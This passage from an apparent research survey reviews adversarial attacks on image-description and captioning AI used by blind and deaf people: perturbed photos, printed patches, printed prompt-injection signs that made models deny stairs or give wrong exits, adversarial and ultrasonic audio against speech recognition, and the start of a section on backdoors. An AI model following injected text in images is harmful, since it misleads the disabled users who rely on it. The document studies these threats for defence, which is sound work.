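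Wang and colleagues inserted whole sentences, and all four models described a photo of pasta cooking on a stove as showing friends gathered around a pizza. But the inserted text often didn't answer the question. In a related experiment, all four models replied "Zoo" when asked how many other plants were in a scene, an answer that would tell any listener something had gone wrong.

A false "no" is much harder to catch. Wang and colleagues asked models about an object that was really there, such as a train or a clock, in each of 518 photos. The models wrongly said the object was absent in 0.3% to 7% of the unaltered photos, but in about 99% or more after the researchers changed each colour value by at most 4 out of 255. The researchers knew the question in advance, which someone posting a picture online normally would not. In a few examples with LLaVA, one altered picture also misled the model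 when the researchers reworded a question on the same topic.

The same method can also keep a user from getting an answer. It made the models refuse at least 88% of 161 harmless requests. In another test, it made answers so long that average processing time rose more than 200-fold. Be My AI shows nothing until its answer is complete, so a user could be left waiting with no output if such an attack worked on its model.

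The encoder-only attack steered Granite-Vision towards a target most often, 41% to 47% of the time, and Phi-3.5-Vision least often, about 2% of the time. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* calls Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust. But Wang and colleagues succeeded in 78% to 96% of trials on a related Phi-3 model by attacking the whole model, so the encoder-only method may be a weak attack on this family. Loosening the limit from 5% to 20% of the colour range did not help against Phi-3.5-Vision, and Gilmer and colleagues treat such a result as a sign that a better attack exists.

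The looser limit, which lets colours change by up to a fifth of their range, raised the targeted success rate on Qwen2.5-VL from 9% to 25%. Changes that large would probably look like heavy noise to a sighted person, so the increase matters mainly when a blind person has no sighted person with them to look at the picture.

### Disrupting an answer and inserting a chosen one

Untargeted attacks through the encoder succeeded more often than targeted ones on every model, usually by a wide margin. Liu and Lao examined this gap by scoring every answer for both disruption (whether the answer changed) and insertion (whether the attacker's content appeared in it).

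The researchers wanted an alteration that would work on any picture, whatever the user asked. They chose seven target phrases, including a web address, a false support email and a claim that an election was rigged. For each phrase, they first computed an artificial picture that pushed several open models towards the phrase in response to 60 different questions. They then used the AnyAttack network to turn that picture into faint noise, which they added to three photos and four screenshots or documents. For each altered file, they asked the models 15 questions.

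Across all models, disruption was almost 90 times as common as insertion when counting any change in wording, and about 62 times as common when counting only changes that the judging model rated substantial. The results differed sharply between models. BLIP-2, which supplied a third of the pairs, showed no detectable change in any of them. When BLIP-2 is excluded, the wording changed in nearly every pair and the judging model rated the change substantial in 70%, but the attacker's content appeared in only 1.1%.

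Even that figure overstates the attack's success, because 31 of the 50 insertions were only loosely related to the target, such as the word "PRESIDENT" in a description of an unrelated photo when the target was the election claim. Another 17 conveyed the intended kind of content but not the exact words. For example, when the target was "tell me your card number" and the image was a scanned shipping bill, DeepSeek-VL described a payment receipt with an account number and bank details. Only the web address appeared word for word. In the case Liu and Lao describe, Qwen2.5-VL produced it when asked to extract the text from a screenshot of computer code.

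Insertions were most common on the bill, at about 1.4%, and on the code screenshot. Liu and Lao suggest that a picture that already contains account details or addresses gives the model more opportunity to produce the attacker's version. Although the rate was still very low, this matters for blind people because they may most need the exact wording when reading bills and screenshots.

An attack that changes 80% of answers may therefore give the attacker almost no control over the content of the new answers. It could still stop a blind person from reading a notice, and that person might act on the altered answer.

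Attacks on files can succeed more often than this low insertion rate. Wang and colleagues succeeded about 90% of the time by computing each perturbation directly for one picture, question and model. Liu and Lao gave up that precision to get noise that they could add to any picture, and they think the AnyAttack network lost the exact wording as a result. A fraudster who sends one invoice to someone using a known open model is closer to the conditions of Wang and colleagues' experiment, while someone who wants to alter thousands of different pictures is closer to those of Liu and Lao's.

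The BLIP-2 result is also uncertain. Liu and Lao offer several explanations, including that BLIP-2 received the pictures at half the width and height, which averages each group of four pixels into one and may smooth the noise away. They did not run the experiment that would distinguish between these explanations. Zhang and colleagues did shift BLIP-2's descriptions somewhat towards their targets under the same limit on visible change, so the model is not immune to all noise of this kind. Finding no detectable change in 2,205 answers is striking, and a fault in the test set-up could also explain it.

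### From test files to apps

Except in Zhang and colleagues' tests on commercial services, the models behind the success rates in the table received the altered pictures more or less directly. Liu and Lao made sure their noise would survive the rounding of colour values when a program saves a PNG file, but that format preserves almost everything else. A messaging service may shrink the picture and compress it as a JPEG before the description app processes it further. An attacker who knows these steps can account for them when calculating the alterations, and an image-scaling attack even relies on the shrinking to reveal hidden content. Printed patches such as CAPatch must also work at different distances and angles. The app may also use an encoder trained to resist perturbations.

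Evidence about closed models is more limited. Wang and colleagues say that their attack transfers poorly between designs, and *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* leaves transfer to future work. Liu and Lao uploaded their most successful picture, the code screenshot, to GPT-4o. It read the code correctly, left out the web address and mentioned distortion in the image, which would be a useful warning to a blind person. This was a single trial, and they kept no transcript. Zhang and colleagues misled Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini in about a third of cases, but both models date from 2024, so the results cannot show whether the models in today's apps are easier or harder to fool.

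None of these success rates measures how listeners react. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, for example, the absurd "Zoo" and a believable but false "no" both count as successes.

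## Physical experiments: patches and text placed in front of a camera

An attacker who leaves a printed pattern or a sign in a blind person's surroundings cannot control how large, sharp or bright it appears in the picture, because that depends on the user's position, the light and the camera. Researchers have still changed models' answers using only printed paper, and they needed less access to the model to do this with words than with computed patterns. Most of these attacks worked best within a few metres and often failed from further away or from a steep angle.

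### What happens between the paper and the model

The share of the picture that a flat sign fills depends roughly on its area, A, its distance from the camera, d, and the angle, θ, by which the camera is off to one side:

share of picture ∝ A × cos θ / d²

A sign that fills 8% of the picture at one metre fills 2% at two metres and 0.5% at four. An attacker needs a sign twice as wide and twice as tall to get the same effect from twice as far away. The sign looks half as wide from 60 degrees to the side as it does from the front.

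Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and cameras add noise in dim light and blur when they move. The app then shrinks and compresses the photo. These steps would probably erase changes of a few colour levels, like those in most attacks on image files. Attackers working with paper therefore use either a bold pattern in one region, called an adversarial patch, or words large enough to read.

### A printed patch that changes the whole sentence

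*CAPatch* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical burglar who wears a patch so that a security camera's log records a bird flying over water instead of a man opening a door. The paper also names tools for blind people as a possible target.

They first used an existing method to compute two patches that fool image classifiers, models that name the main object in a picture. One patch added "bus" to 40% of descriptions and the other added "bird" to 32%, but the patches removed words for people from only about 11%. The descriptions still included the rest of the scene, so one had a horse "eating a large bird in the grass".

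To replace the whole sentence, the researchers computed a patch that minimised a sum of four parts:

L = L_caption + α L_detection + β L_attention + γ L_smooth

L_caption is low when the model scores each word of the target sentence higher than every other word. Some description models first pick out regions that seem to contain objects, so L_detection rewards a patch that they pick out. L_attention makes the model rely on the patch when it writes words that carry content, such as "bird" and "water". When this effect was too strong, the model wrote that a bird was flying over a bird. L_smooth penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because a printer or camera would lose them. The weights α, β and γ balance the parts.

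The attacker does not know where the patch will appear in the picture or what will be behind it. The researchers therefore minimised the average of L over thousands of photos, placing the patch at random positions and varying its size, rotation, brightness and contrast. This technique, called expectation over transformation, favours patterns that work under many conditions over those that are perfect for only one.

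Four volunteers wore a printed patch measuring 30 by 30 centimetres on their clothes while an iPhone 12 filmed them. The patch filled 5% of the picture. At 1080p, it replaced the whole description in 94.5% of frames and removed every word for a person in all of them. The paper's main figure for replacing whole sentences, 73.1%, is an average over five video resolutions, with results ranging from about 17% at 360p to 95% at 4K. An app that shrinks photos heavily might therefore make the patch less effective.

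The patch replaced the description in 79% of frames in a nearly dark hallway and in at least 93% of frames in four brighter places. As one volunteer walked towards the camera, the success rate stayed above 80% from 2.9 metres to 0.9 metres. A longer lens extended the range to 8.7 metres.

These percentages are less precise than they look, because neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical. The 3,000 frames in the main physical test came from only 20 five-second clips of four people. The test also used a white-box attack on older models that write one sentence and cannot answer questions. The researchers tried using patches computed for one model against another only in simulation, and only when both models had the same type of encoder. In those trials, the patches replaced the whole description in 31% of cases and hid the people in 70%.

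Printed patches can also affect newer kinds of model. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), a patch on a wall made a robot arm reach for a watch instead of a toy bee in 8 of 15 trials. An earlier method succeeded in 4 of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model controlled the arm's movements, so the result is only indirect evidence about image descriptions.

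### Using words instead of a pattern

An attacker can write misleading words without computing anything, and people design letters to stay legible at a distance and from the side. For *SCAM* (2025), nine people photographed objects next to misleading handwritten words, with different phones and in different light. The collection also includes the same scenes without the words and with words added digitally. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reports that the misleading words lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average, and that digital words had about the same effect as handwritten ones. Digital tests may therefore indicate fairly well how paper signs affect these models, provided the sign is legible in the camera image.

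In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) tried to make false words look natural in a photo. They gave GPT-4o the photo, a question and the correct answer. GPT-4o chose a believable wrong answer and a suitable surface, and an image generator drew the words there. In a photo of an ice-cream freezer, the method put "veggies" on the wall above. An experiment with another model showed that words worked best when they suited both the question and the scene.

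Adding words to digital images raised GPT-4o's error rate on 500 everyday questions from 35.6% to 52.4%. Cao and colleagues also printed the words and photographed them in real places, but they presented only four examples and no success rate. Their attacker also has to know the question, which a stranger who leaves a sign in a station usually would not.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of printed signs on a real robotic vehicle. Another vehicle blocked its path, so the model in control should have told it to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o told the vehicle to move forward in 4% of cases. A sign with an instruction to proceed raised this to 88% when attached to the obstacle and 93% when placed beside it. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with the sign on the obstacle and 42% with the sign beside it.

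The researchers had searched for effective wording and colours. In a simulated drone landing, they misled GPT-4o in 73% of cases after optimising both, compared with 26% using good wording in plain black and white and 6% using poor wording in optimised colours. Their attacker could query the model in advance and knew the developer's standing instructions. A person putting up a sign in a shop might not have that access or knowledge.

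GPT-4o's explanation included the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but ended with the false conclusion, based on the sign, that it was safe to move. A blind person who heard the whole explanation would have good reason to stop, but one who had asked for a yes or no might hear only the conclusion.

### Signs in front of smart glasses

*Devil in the Lens* is the experiment closest to a blind person's situation. Li and colleagues tested signs that an attacker might put in front of someone wearing smart glasses. They assumed that the attacker knows the kind of place, such as a staircase, but not what the wearer will ask. GPT-5.2 wrote candidate texts of up to 15 words for each kind of place. The researchers added each text below ordinary photos, asked questions a wearer might ask, and selected the most effective texts to print.

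Three of the six scenarios concerned decisions, with text meant to make the model refuse to describe the scene, give the wrong direction to an exit, or deny that there were stairs ahead. The other three concerned content, with text meant to make the model insert an offensive word, describe a person negatively, or put a negative slant on a poster or notice. The researchers tested 12 models on 600 digitally altered images, 100 for each scenario, and on more than 200 photos taken indoors through Meta smart glasses.

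An attack counted as a success only if the model gave the wrong exit direction as its own answer, without attributing it to the injected text. This rule is sensible for blind users, who can question a direction if they know it came from a notice.

The following success rates are for seven of the models, in bright photos taken within two metres of the text.

| Model | Refusal | Wrong exit | Stairs denied | Person described negatively | Negative slant | Offensive word |
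|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.6% | 0% | 61.5% | 53.8% | 15.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.7% | 0% | 61.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23.0% | 88.4% | 76.9% | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8% | 53.8% | 0% | 92.3% | 30.7% | 34.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42.3% | 30.7% | 69.2% | 0% | 11.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 3.8% | 19.2% | 0% | 19.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69.2% | 7.6% | 26.5% |

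Attacks that affected decisions generally worked better than those that affected content. This is dangerous for blind users, because a false statement about stairs can lead directly to a fall. Offensive words are also harmful, but many of the models never produced any.

A model's resistance in one scenario is a poor predictor of its resistance in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash denied that there were stairs in 88% of photos, and Gemini 3 Flash never did, but Gemini 3 Flash gave the wrong exit more than twice as often. A developer who tested only the staircase before switching to the newer model would have missed this. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, also found that models differ substantially in their vulnerability to text instructions in images, though they did not test printed signs.

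The largest Qwen model was much more vulnerable than the smallest, possibly because a model has to read a sign before it can follow it. Blind people want models that can read small print from further away, but that improvement could also let attackers place text further from the camera. Reading ability is not the whole explanation, though, because the exit signs never worked on Claude Sonnet 4, while the text about stairs often did.

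### How reliable the smart-glasses results are

The abstract of *Devil in the Lens* gives a maximum success rate of 60% in real settings, but five results in the detailed comparison of models and tasks are 100%. The 60% figure is probably an average over all six scenarios. Attacks on Qwen3-VL-235B, the most vulnerable model, succeeded 61.2% of the time in photos taken from the front.

Nearly all the rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that each is based on about 26 photos, although Li and colleagues do not state the number. If so, GPT-4o's 61.5% for stairs is 16 of 26, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 78%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 13%, and a rate of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 87%. These ranges may be too narrow, because photos of the same sign in the same room are not independent tests.

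The main results also do not include the same scenes without the text for comparison. A model that cannot make out an exit sign and guesses between left and right will be wrong half the time, so Llama 4 Scout's 31% could be ordinary error. The paper's test of a defence, in which software blurred suspicious text before the model received the photo, provides an indirect comparison. Wrong exit directions fell to 12% or less for every model, so ordinary errors probably explain only a small part of the higher rates.

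GPT-5.2 wrote the candidate texts and also judged whether each attack had succeeded. An automatic judge can apply the same rule to thousands of answers, but it may misclassify vague ones, such as an answer that mentions stairs and then calls the way ahead clear. A blind listener might stop on hearing such an answer, whatever the judge decided. No blind people took part, so the study cannot show how often someone would have walked on.

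The researchers used the glasses only as a camera and gave the photos to 12 general models. They did not test Meta's own assistant for the glasses, and that assistant may have different instructions or filters. Some of the models were old by the time the study appeared in July 2026. GPT-4o, for example, dates from 2024. The researchers had access to GPT-5.2, but they used it as a tool and did not attack it.

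### Distance, angle and light

Distance mattered most in the smart-glasses study. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested longer distances with a small vehicle that carried a camera and queried a model for directions. The attacker did not know the question either, but did know the name the developer had given the assistant, which is public for commercial assistants, and addressed the printed text to it. In a small trial with four models, a command worked on all four when it used the right name and on none when it used the wrong one.

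| Model | Study | 1 m | 2 m | 2.5 m | 3 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Li and colleagues | 26.2% | 4.8% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Li and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% | 28.6% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | Ling and colleagues | 93% | 91% | not tested | 82% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ling and colleagues | 99% | 98% | not tested | 89% | 28% |

At two metres, GPT-4o followed the text in 5% of cases in one study and 91% in the other. Several differences could explain this gap. Ling and colleagues addressed the model by name and tested only navigation, while the figures from the smart-glasses study appear to combine all six scenarios, including some in which GPT-4o never followed the text. The signs may also have differed in size. Ling and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's word appeared in the answer, and they did not report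 how often it appeared without the sign. Two metres of distance therefore does not guarantee safety, and an attacker can print larger letters to increase the range.

The attack also succeeded less often at steep angles. In the vehicle tests, it misled GPT-4o 93% of the time from the front, 69% from 45 degrees and 12% from 60 degrees. From 60 degrees, its success rate was 31% or lower against all six models, although Ling and colleagues describe it as "highly robust to variations in viewpoint". Ten volunteers rated the legibility of the text in the 60-degree photos 3 out of 5, so a sighted passer-by could have read at least some of it even though it usually failed to mislead the models.

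Light had less effect. Qwen3-VL-235B's rate in the smart-glasses study fell only from 55% in bright light to 48% in dim light, and GPT-4o still followed the text in 95% of the night-time vehicle tests. Blur had a larger effect, and GPT-4o's rate dropped from 93% to 30% when driving over rough grass shook the vehicle's camera.

A blind person's photos may be tilted, blurred or badly framed, which could protect them from some malicious signs. But the same faults make genuine signs hard to read, so description apps try to correct them. Spoken directions for aiming the camera help the user take a closer, straighter photo, which might also make a malicious sign more effective. If a person asks for several descriptions while walking towards an exit, any of the photos could mislead the app, and the sign appears larger in each successive one.

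### Text that sighted people may overlook

A printed command in plain English might alarm a sighted companion or staff member. To avoid this, Li and colleagues also printed texts in Chinese and German, and others in fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. They concluded that these versions could still mislead the models, but did not report separate success rates for them in their main results.

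In the vehicle study, text in other languages misled the models less often than English text did. GPT-4o followed English text in 95% of cases and Chinese, French or Spanish text in 87% to 88%. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 98% to between 19% and 24%, and a Llama model from 92% to between 12% and 18%. Burbano and colleagues also misled GPT-4o with Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English in a driving test, but showed only single examples. An attacker can therefore use a foreign language to disguise the text effectively with only some models, and only if passers-by cannot read it.

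A camera can record text in fluorescent ink only while an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow, and people can see the glow too. The ink mainly gives the attacker control over timing, since they can switch on the lamp as the target approaches and leave an apparently blank surface afterwards. A screen gives the same control because the attacker can delete the message. In the vehicle tests, text on a screen worked in 98% of cases on five of the six models, but in only 5% on the Llama model.

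## Laboratory attacks on speech captions and sound alerts

In experiments, faint sounds added to speech have made speech-recognition models write sentences nobody said, drop words and leave captions blank. Many of these attacks worked nearly every time when researchers had a recording of the speech and the model's weights. They worked much less often when the audio was played through a loudspeaker in a room. Live speech is harder still to attack because the attacker has to act before the speaker has said the words. Even without an attack, Whisper and similar models add sentences nobody said, so a false caption is weak evidence of tampering.

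### Adding sound to a recording

Before 2018, the best targeted attack on speech recognition could only turn a phrase into one that sounded similar. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made DeepSpeech, a model with freely available weights, write any sentence they chose. They looked for an added sound, δ, that solves this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ

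Here x is the original recording and t is the target sentence. ℓ measures how unlikely the model is to write that sentence, ‖δ‖² is the energy of the added sound, and c sets the balance between the two. The limit, τ, applies to loudness in decibels:

dB(x) = max 20 · log₁₀(xᵢ)

Each xᵢ is one measurement from the microphone, so the formula picks out the loudest instant. The difference is negative because the added sound is quieter than the speech, and every 20 decibels is a factor of ten in amplitude. Whenever Carlini and Wagner found a sound that worked, they lowered τ and searched again, until they could find nothing quieter.

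Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong sentences at random for each. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, even though a single misspelling would have counted as a failure. On average, the added sound was 31 decibels quieter than the speech, peaking at about 3% of its level. They compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. In some attacks the added sound was only 15 decibels quieter, or about 18% of the speech level, which a listener might well notice.

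Removing speech took less added noise than inserting it. The researchers could get any phrase transcribed as silence with added noise at −45 decibels or below, but needed about −20 decibels to get classical music transcribed as a chosen sentence. Each extra character in the target text required slightly more noise.

Random noise too faint to affect the transcript of an ordinary recording was enough to defeat these attacks. The attacks survived such noise when the researchers made the added sound about 10 decibels louder, and survived MP3 compression when they made it about 15 decibels louder. But none of the examples worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone, so Carlini and Wagner considered the real-world threat limited.

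### How one lost word can reverse an instruction

Suppose a pharmacist says, "Do not take these tablets with the blood thinner you already use," and the caption leaves out "not". Researchers usually score captions by word error rate:

word error rate = 100 × (D + I + S) / N

D is the number of words the model left out, I the number it added, S the number it replaced, and N the number the person said. The pharmacist said 12 words and the caption left out one, so the error rate is 1/12, or about 8%.

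A different caption might read, "Don't take the tablet with the blood thinners you already use." It gives the right advice but has five errors, or 42%. Some scoring software expands "don't" to "do not" first, which lowers the error rate to 25%, but the caption that could put the patient in hospital still scores better.

If the pharmacist says 1,500 words over a whole appointment, losing one adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the word error rate. The largest Whisper model gets 1.6% of words wrong even on clear recordings of people reading aloud, which would mean 24 ordinary errors in the same appointment.

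*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) also warns that word error rate can conceal harm. A reader can easily work out that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but has no such clue when a fluent sentence is false. The survey *SoK* (2020) classifies attacks by how much sound the attacker changes and how much of the transcript changes as a result, from a single speech sound to a whole sentence, but neither quantity measures how much the meaning changes.

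An attacker with the pharmacist's recording and the weights of a model like DeepSpeech could probably alter the audio so that the caption omits "not". Carlini and Wagner's method could make a recording transcribe as any chosen sentence, and this attack only needs to drop one of 12 words. Doing the same to live speech is much harder.

### Attacks on Whisper

OpenAI's Whisper, trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, transcribes well despite ordinary background noise. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) found that it is still vulnerable to noise computed to mislead it. They altered 17 recordings to try to make nine Whisper models transcribe them as a voice command that would open a malicious website. The success rate ranged from 53% to 100% across the models and was 82% for the largest.

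With 17 recordings, each one changes the success rate by about six percentage points. The paper also states that an attack counted as successful only if the speech was at least 30 decibels stronger than the added noise, but the average differences for the two largest models were 29.5 and 26.6 decibels. The success rates for those two models may therefore include attacks that should have counted as failures. Each attack on the medium-sized model took about 25 minutes on a data-centre chip.

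Olivier and Raj also attacked the step in which multilingual Whisper models detect the language. When they made the medium model mistake Armenian or Lithuanian for another language, the word error rate rose above 100%, which is possible because added words count as errors. The transcripts were mostly a nonsensical mix of two languages. The model detects the language only if nobody has specified it, so a user who sets it by hand should be safe from this attack.

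All of these attacks except one version of the language attack needed noise computed for a particular recording. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) found a single 0.64-second sound that leaves the transcript blank when added before almost any speech. Whisper ends each transcript with a special marker that users never see. The researchers computed the sound to make Whisper write this marker first, so that it stops before transcribing a word. The sound probably resembles a short burst of static.

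Researchers computed one sound for each of eight Whisper models, from the smallest to the medium size. These sounds produced blank transcripts in 97.8% to 99.7% of cases on audiobook recordings, and in more than 92% of cases on TED talks, BBC programmes and short clips from volunteers. Random noise of the same length had no effect.

The failed attacks also matter to caption readers because they still removed words. They tended to involve long recordings, and the medium model's transcripts of these shrank from 43 words to 25 on average. Nearly all the changes were omissions, so a reader would see words the speaker really said, with others missing. This may be harder to notice than a blank screen, which a deaf person would recognize as a fault if they could see people talking.

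Raina and colleagues tested the attack only on audio files. They think a sound computed for some Whisper models is unlikely to work on others, and they did not test the largest model. Whisper processes speech in pieces of up to 30 seconds, so an attacker would presumably have to repeat the sound at the start of each piece to keep captions blank throughout a meeting.

### Playing the sound in a room

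In a room, the microphone picks up each sound directly and then again as echoes from the walls and furniture. The echoes depend on the size of the room and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, which an attacker seldom knows. *IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) therefore simulated many rooms and looked for sounds that worked across them on average. CAPatch used the same idea for patches seen from different distances and angles.

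Schönherr and colleagues had full access to Kaldi, the widely used speech-recognition toolkit they attacked. They prepared 20 altered recordings for each test and counted one as a success only if Kaldi transcribed the target sentence without error. In a laboratory with short echoes, at most 5 of the 20 succeeded. With longer echoes, the best result was 2 of 20, and it was the same when the researchers tried to hide the added sound from human listeners. One recording worked in an office while the loudspeaker stood outside the open door.

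An attacker who prepares recordings in advance can test many and use only the best, so a low success rate matters less. Someone who can replace a station's recorded announcement could spend days finding a version that turns "platform fifteen" into "platform two" in travellers' captions. A full search for ten seconds of audio took about 80 minutes, and up to four times as long when the researchers simulated longer echoes, so this method is far too slow to use against a live speaker.

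Attacks can also be inaudible. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) moved voice commands above 20 kilohertz, beyond the range of human hearing. The microphone's circuits distort such a signal, which recreates the command inside the device, and assistants including Siri and Alexa recognised it. *SUAD* (2025) sent ultrasound to voice assistants through solid material. *LaserAdv* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) attacked speech recognition with a laser from up to 120 metres away.

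Voice assistants respond to short commands, often when nobody else is speaking, but a caption attack usually has to work while someone is speaking. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation*, published in 2024, describes an attack closer to that situation, which alters the transcript during a person's speech. It uses ultrasound because people in the room might notice and react to an audible attack. Phones that caption conversations have the same kind of microphone as voice assistants, so these attacks might also affect captions, but the evidence is indirect.

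### Disrupting captions of live speech

An attacker who computes a disruptive sound for words a person has just said is too late, because the microphone has already recorded them. In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) trained a neural network to predict a sound that would disrupt recognition of the speaker's next words. The network uses the last two seconds of speech to produce half a second of sound, which a loudspeaker plays half a second later. Chiquier and colleagues wanted to protect conversations from eavesdropping software, and they compare the sound to a quiet air conditioner.

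In simulated live speech, the sound raised DeepSpeech's word error rate from 11.3% to 80.2%. With a sound predicted for a different speaker, the rate was only 35.0%, so much of the effect came from matching the sound to the speech. The researchers also played the sound in real rooms but published only a few examples.

This untargeted attack disrupted long words such as "remembered" most and common words such as "the" and "they" least. "Not" is short and common, so the method might disrupt most of the pharmacist's sentence but leave that crucial word intact. An attacker who wanted to remove only "not" would have to know when it was coming, which is easier in a prepared speech or a routine safety announcement than in a conversation.

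The sound was much less effective against wav2vec 2.0, a model the researchers had not used in training, raising its error rate from 3.8% to 28.0%. Plain white noise with 12.5 times the amplitude raised it to 70.3%, according to the same paper. An attacker who only wants to ruin the captions can play loud noise instead if nobody nearby can hear.

Hearing people could follow the disrupted speech well, making only 4% more errors when transcribing it than when transcribing the original. A hearing companion might therefore carry on talking, unaware that the deaf person's captions have become useless. They would notice if they were reading the same captions, as hearing people in video meetings sometimes do, or if the deaf person's reply made no sense.

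Research on audio CAPTCHAs offers more evidence that speech can be clear to people and unusable for software. These tests play letters, digits or words so that blind people can prove to a website that they are human. In *Attacks as Defenses*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) reviewed 20 attacks as possible ways to keep software from passing the tests. Only one of the three they tried transferred well enough between speech-recognition models, and adding noise undid it.

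Abdullah and colleagues then designed their own method, intended to make even an unknown model write nothing. They estimated that software had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of transcribing one of their CAPTCHAs correctly, while people transcribed them more accurately than they did Google's CAPTCHAs. The method works on short prepared recordings, so the result is little evidence of how it would work in a conversation. In 2025, Jin, Cao and colleagues reported in *Whispering Under the Eaves* that their privacy tool was highly effective in real-time use against commercial speech recognition and newer systems built on large language models.

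| Work | Model | Access | How the sound reached the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | DeepSpeech | Full weights | File | Chosen sentence in 100% of attempts |
| Schönherr and colleagues | Kaldi | Full weights | Loudspeaker in a room | Chosen sentence from at most 5 of 20 recordings |
| Chiquier and colleagues | DeepSpeech | Full weights | File, simulating live speech | Word error rate rose from 11.3% to 80.2% |
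| Chiquier and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 | None; transfer | File, simulating live speech | Word error rate rose from 3.8% to 28.0% |
| Olivier and Raj | Nine Whisper models | Full weights | File | Chosen sentence in 53–100% of attempts |
| Raina and colleagues | Eight Whisper models | Full weights | File | Blank transcript in 97.8–99.7% of audiobook recordings |

The studies in the table scored their attacks by comparing transcripts. None had deaf people read the altered captions, so the results do not show which false captions a deaf reader would believe.

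### Sentences that Whisper adds without an attack

In spring 2023, Koenecke and colleagues sent 13,140 short recordings of interviews to OpenAI's Whisper service. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. For 187 of the recordings, or 1.4%, Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. One person said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper continued with instructions for mixing softened butter.

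Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the transcripts with added text to be harmful, because they contained violence, made-up facts about people, or false signs of authority such as a link to a website. Added text appeared in 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of other speakers, and was more likely when a recording had long pauses. At the overall rate of 1.4%, an hour of speech cut into ten-second pieces would contain about five such passages. OpenAI later improved the service, and by December 2023 only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced added text.

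Koenecke and colleagues selected the 187 recordings because Whisper failed on them, which favoured its competitors. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies added nothing comparable to their transcripts of these recordings, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. Newer models from other developers have the same fault. In tests on noise without speech, *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25.2% of files and FunASR for 29.3%.

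How often Whisper hallucinates on such sounds depends heavily on the test. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% for the large-v3 model. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.9% for the same model on another collection, and 27.3% after adjusting its internal calculations. The fault may also spread, because developers have trained smaller models on Whisper's transcripts, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out.

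*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compares non-speech sounds that make Whisper hallucinate text to "accidental" adversarial examples. A prankster could trigger these errors by playing music or noise during a pause in a conversation, without computing an adversarial signal. But they could not choose the words, and the result would look exactly like an ordinary error.

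Live captions often leave no recording, but an investigator who has one could run it through the model again to help tell an attack from an ordinary error. A sound computed to produce one sentence should normally produce it again, while the text Whisper adds by mistake often changes between runs. Koenecke and colleagues used those changes to find added text by comparing two runs. Their method could not detect added text that stayed the same, and the 2025 study of non-speech sounds found that Whisper adds some phrases often enough to list them. A recurring "thanks for watching" therefore suggests an ordinary error, while the same false account number on every run would be much more suspicious.

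### Alarms and doorbells

Phones can also alert deaf people to a smoke alarm, a doorbell or a crying baby. The software typically scores each sound on a fixed list and sends an alert when a score is high enough. The attacker's calculation should be simpler than for captions, because the attacker has to raise or lower only one score instead of producing a whole sentence. But all the experiments above concerned speech, so their success rates cannot be applied to alerts.

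An attacker can cause a false doorbell alert by playing a recording of a doorbell, which would fool a hearing person too. Suppressing a real smoke-alarm alert would be far more dangerous. Smoke alarms are very loud, so the attacker would probably need a loudspeaker close to the phone, or access to the phone itself, which would also let them turn the alerts off.

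## Experiments that alter the model: poisoned data and backdoors

An attacker who alters the model doesn't have to change the user's photo or play sounds near the user's microphone. In one experiment, 50 altered examples in a small training set made a model misidentify a dashboard warning light in most photos, though the model still did about as well as before on standard tests. In another, a speech-recognition model replaced one actor's words with a false sentence but seldom did so for other people. Researchers ran these experiments on models in a laboratory, not on apps for blind or deaf people.

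### How training turns altered examples into false descriptions

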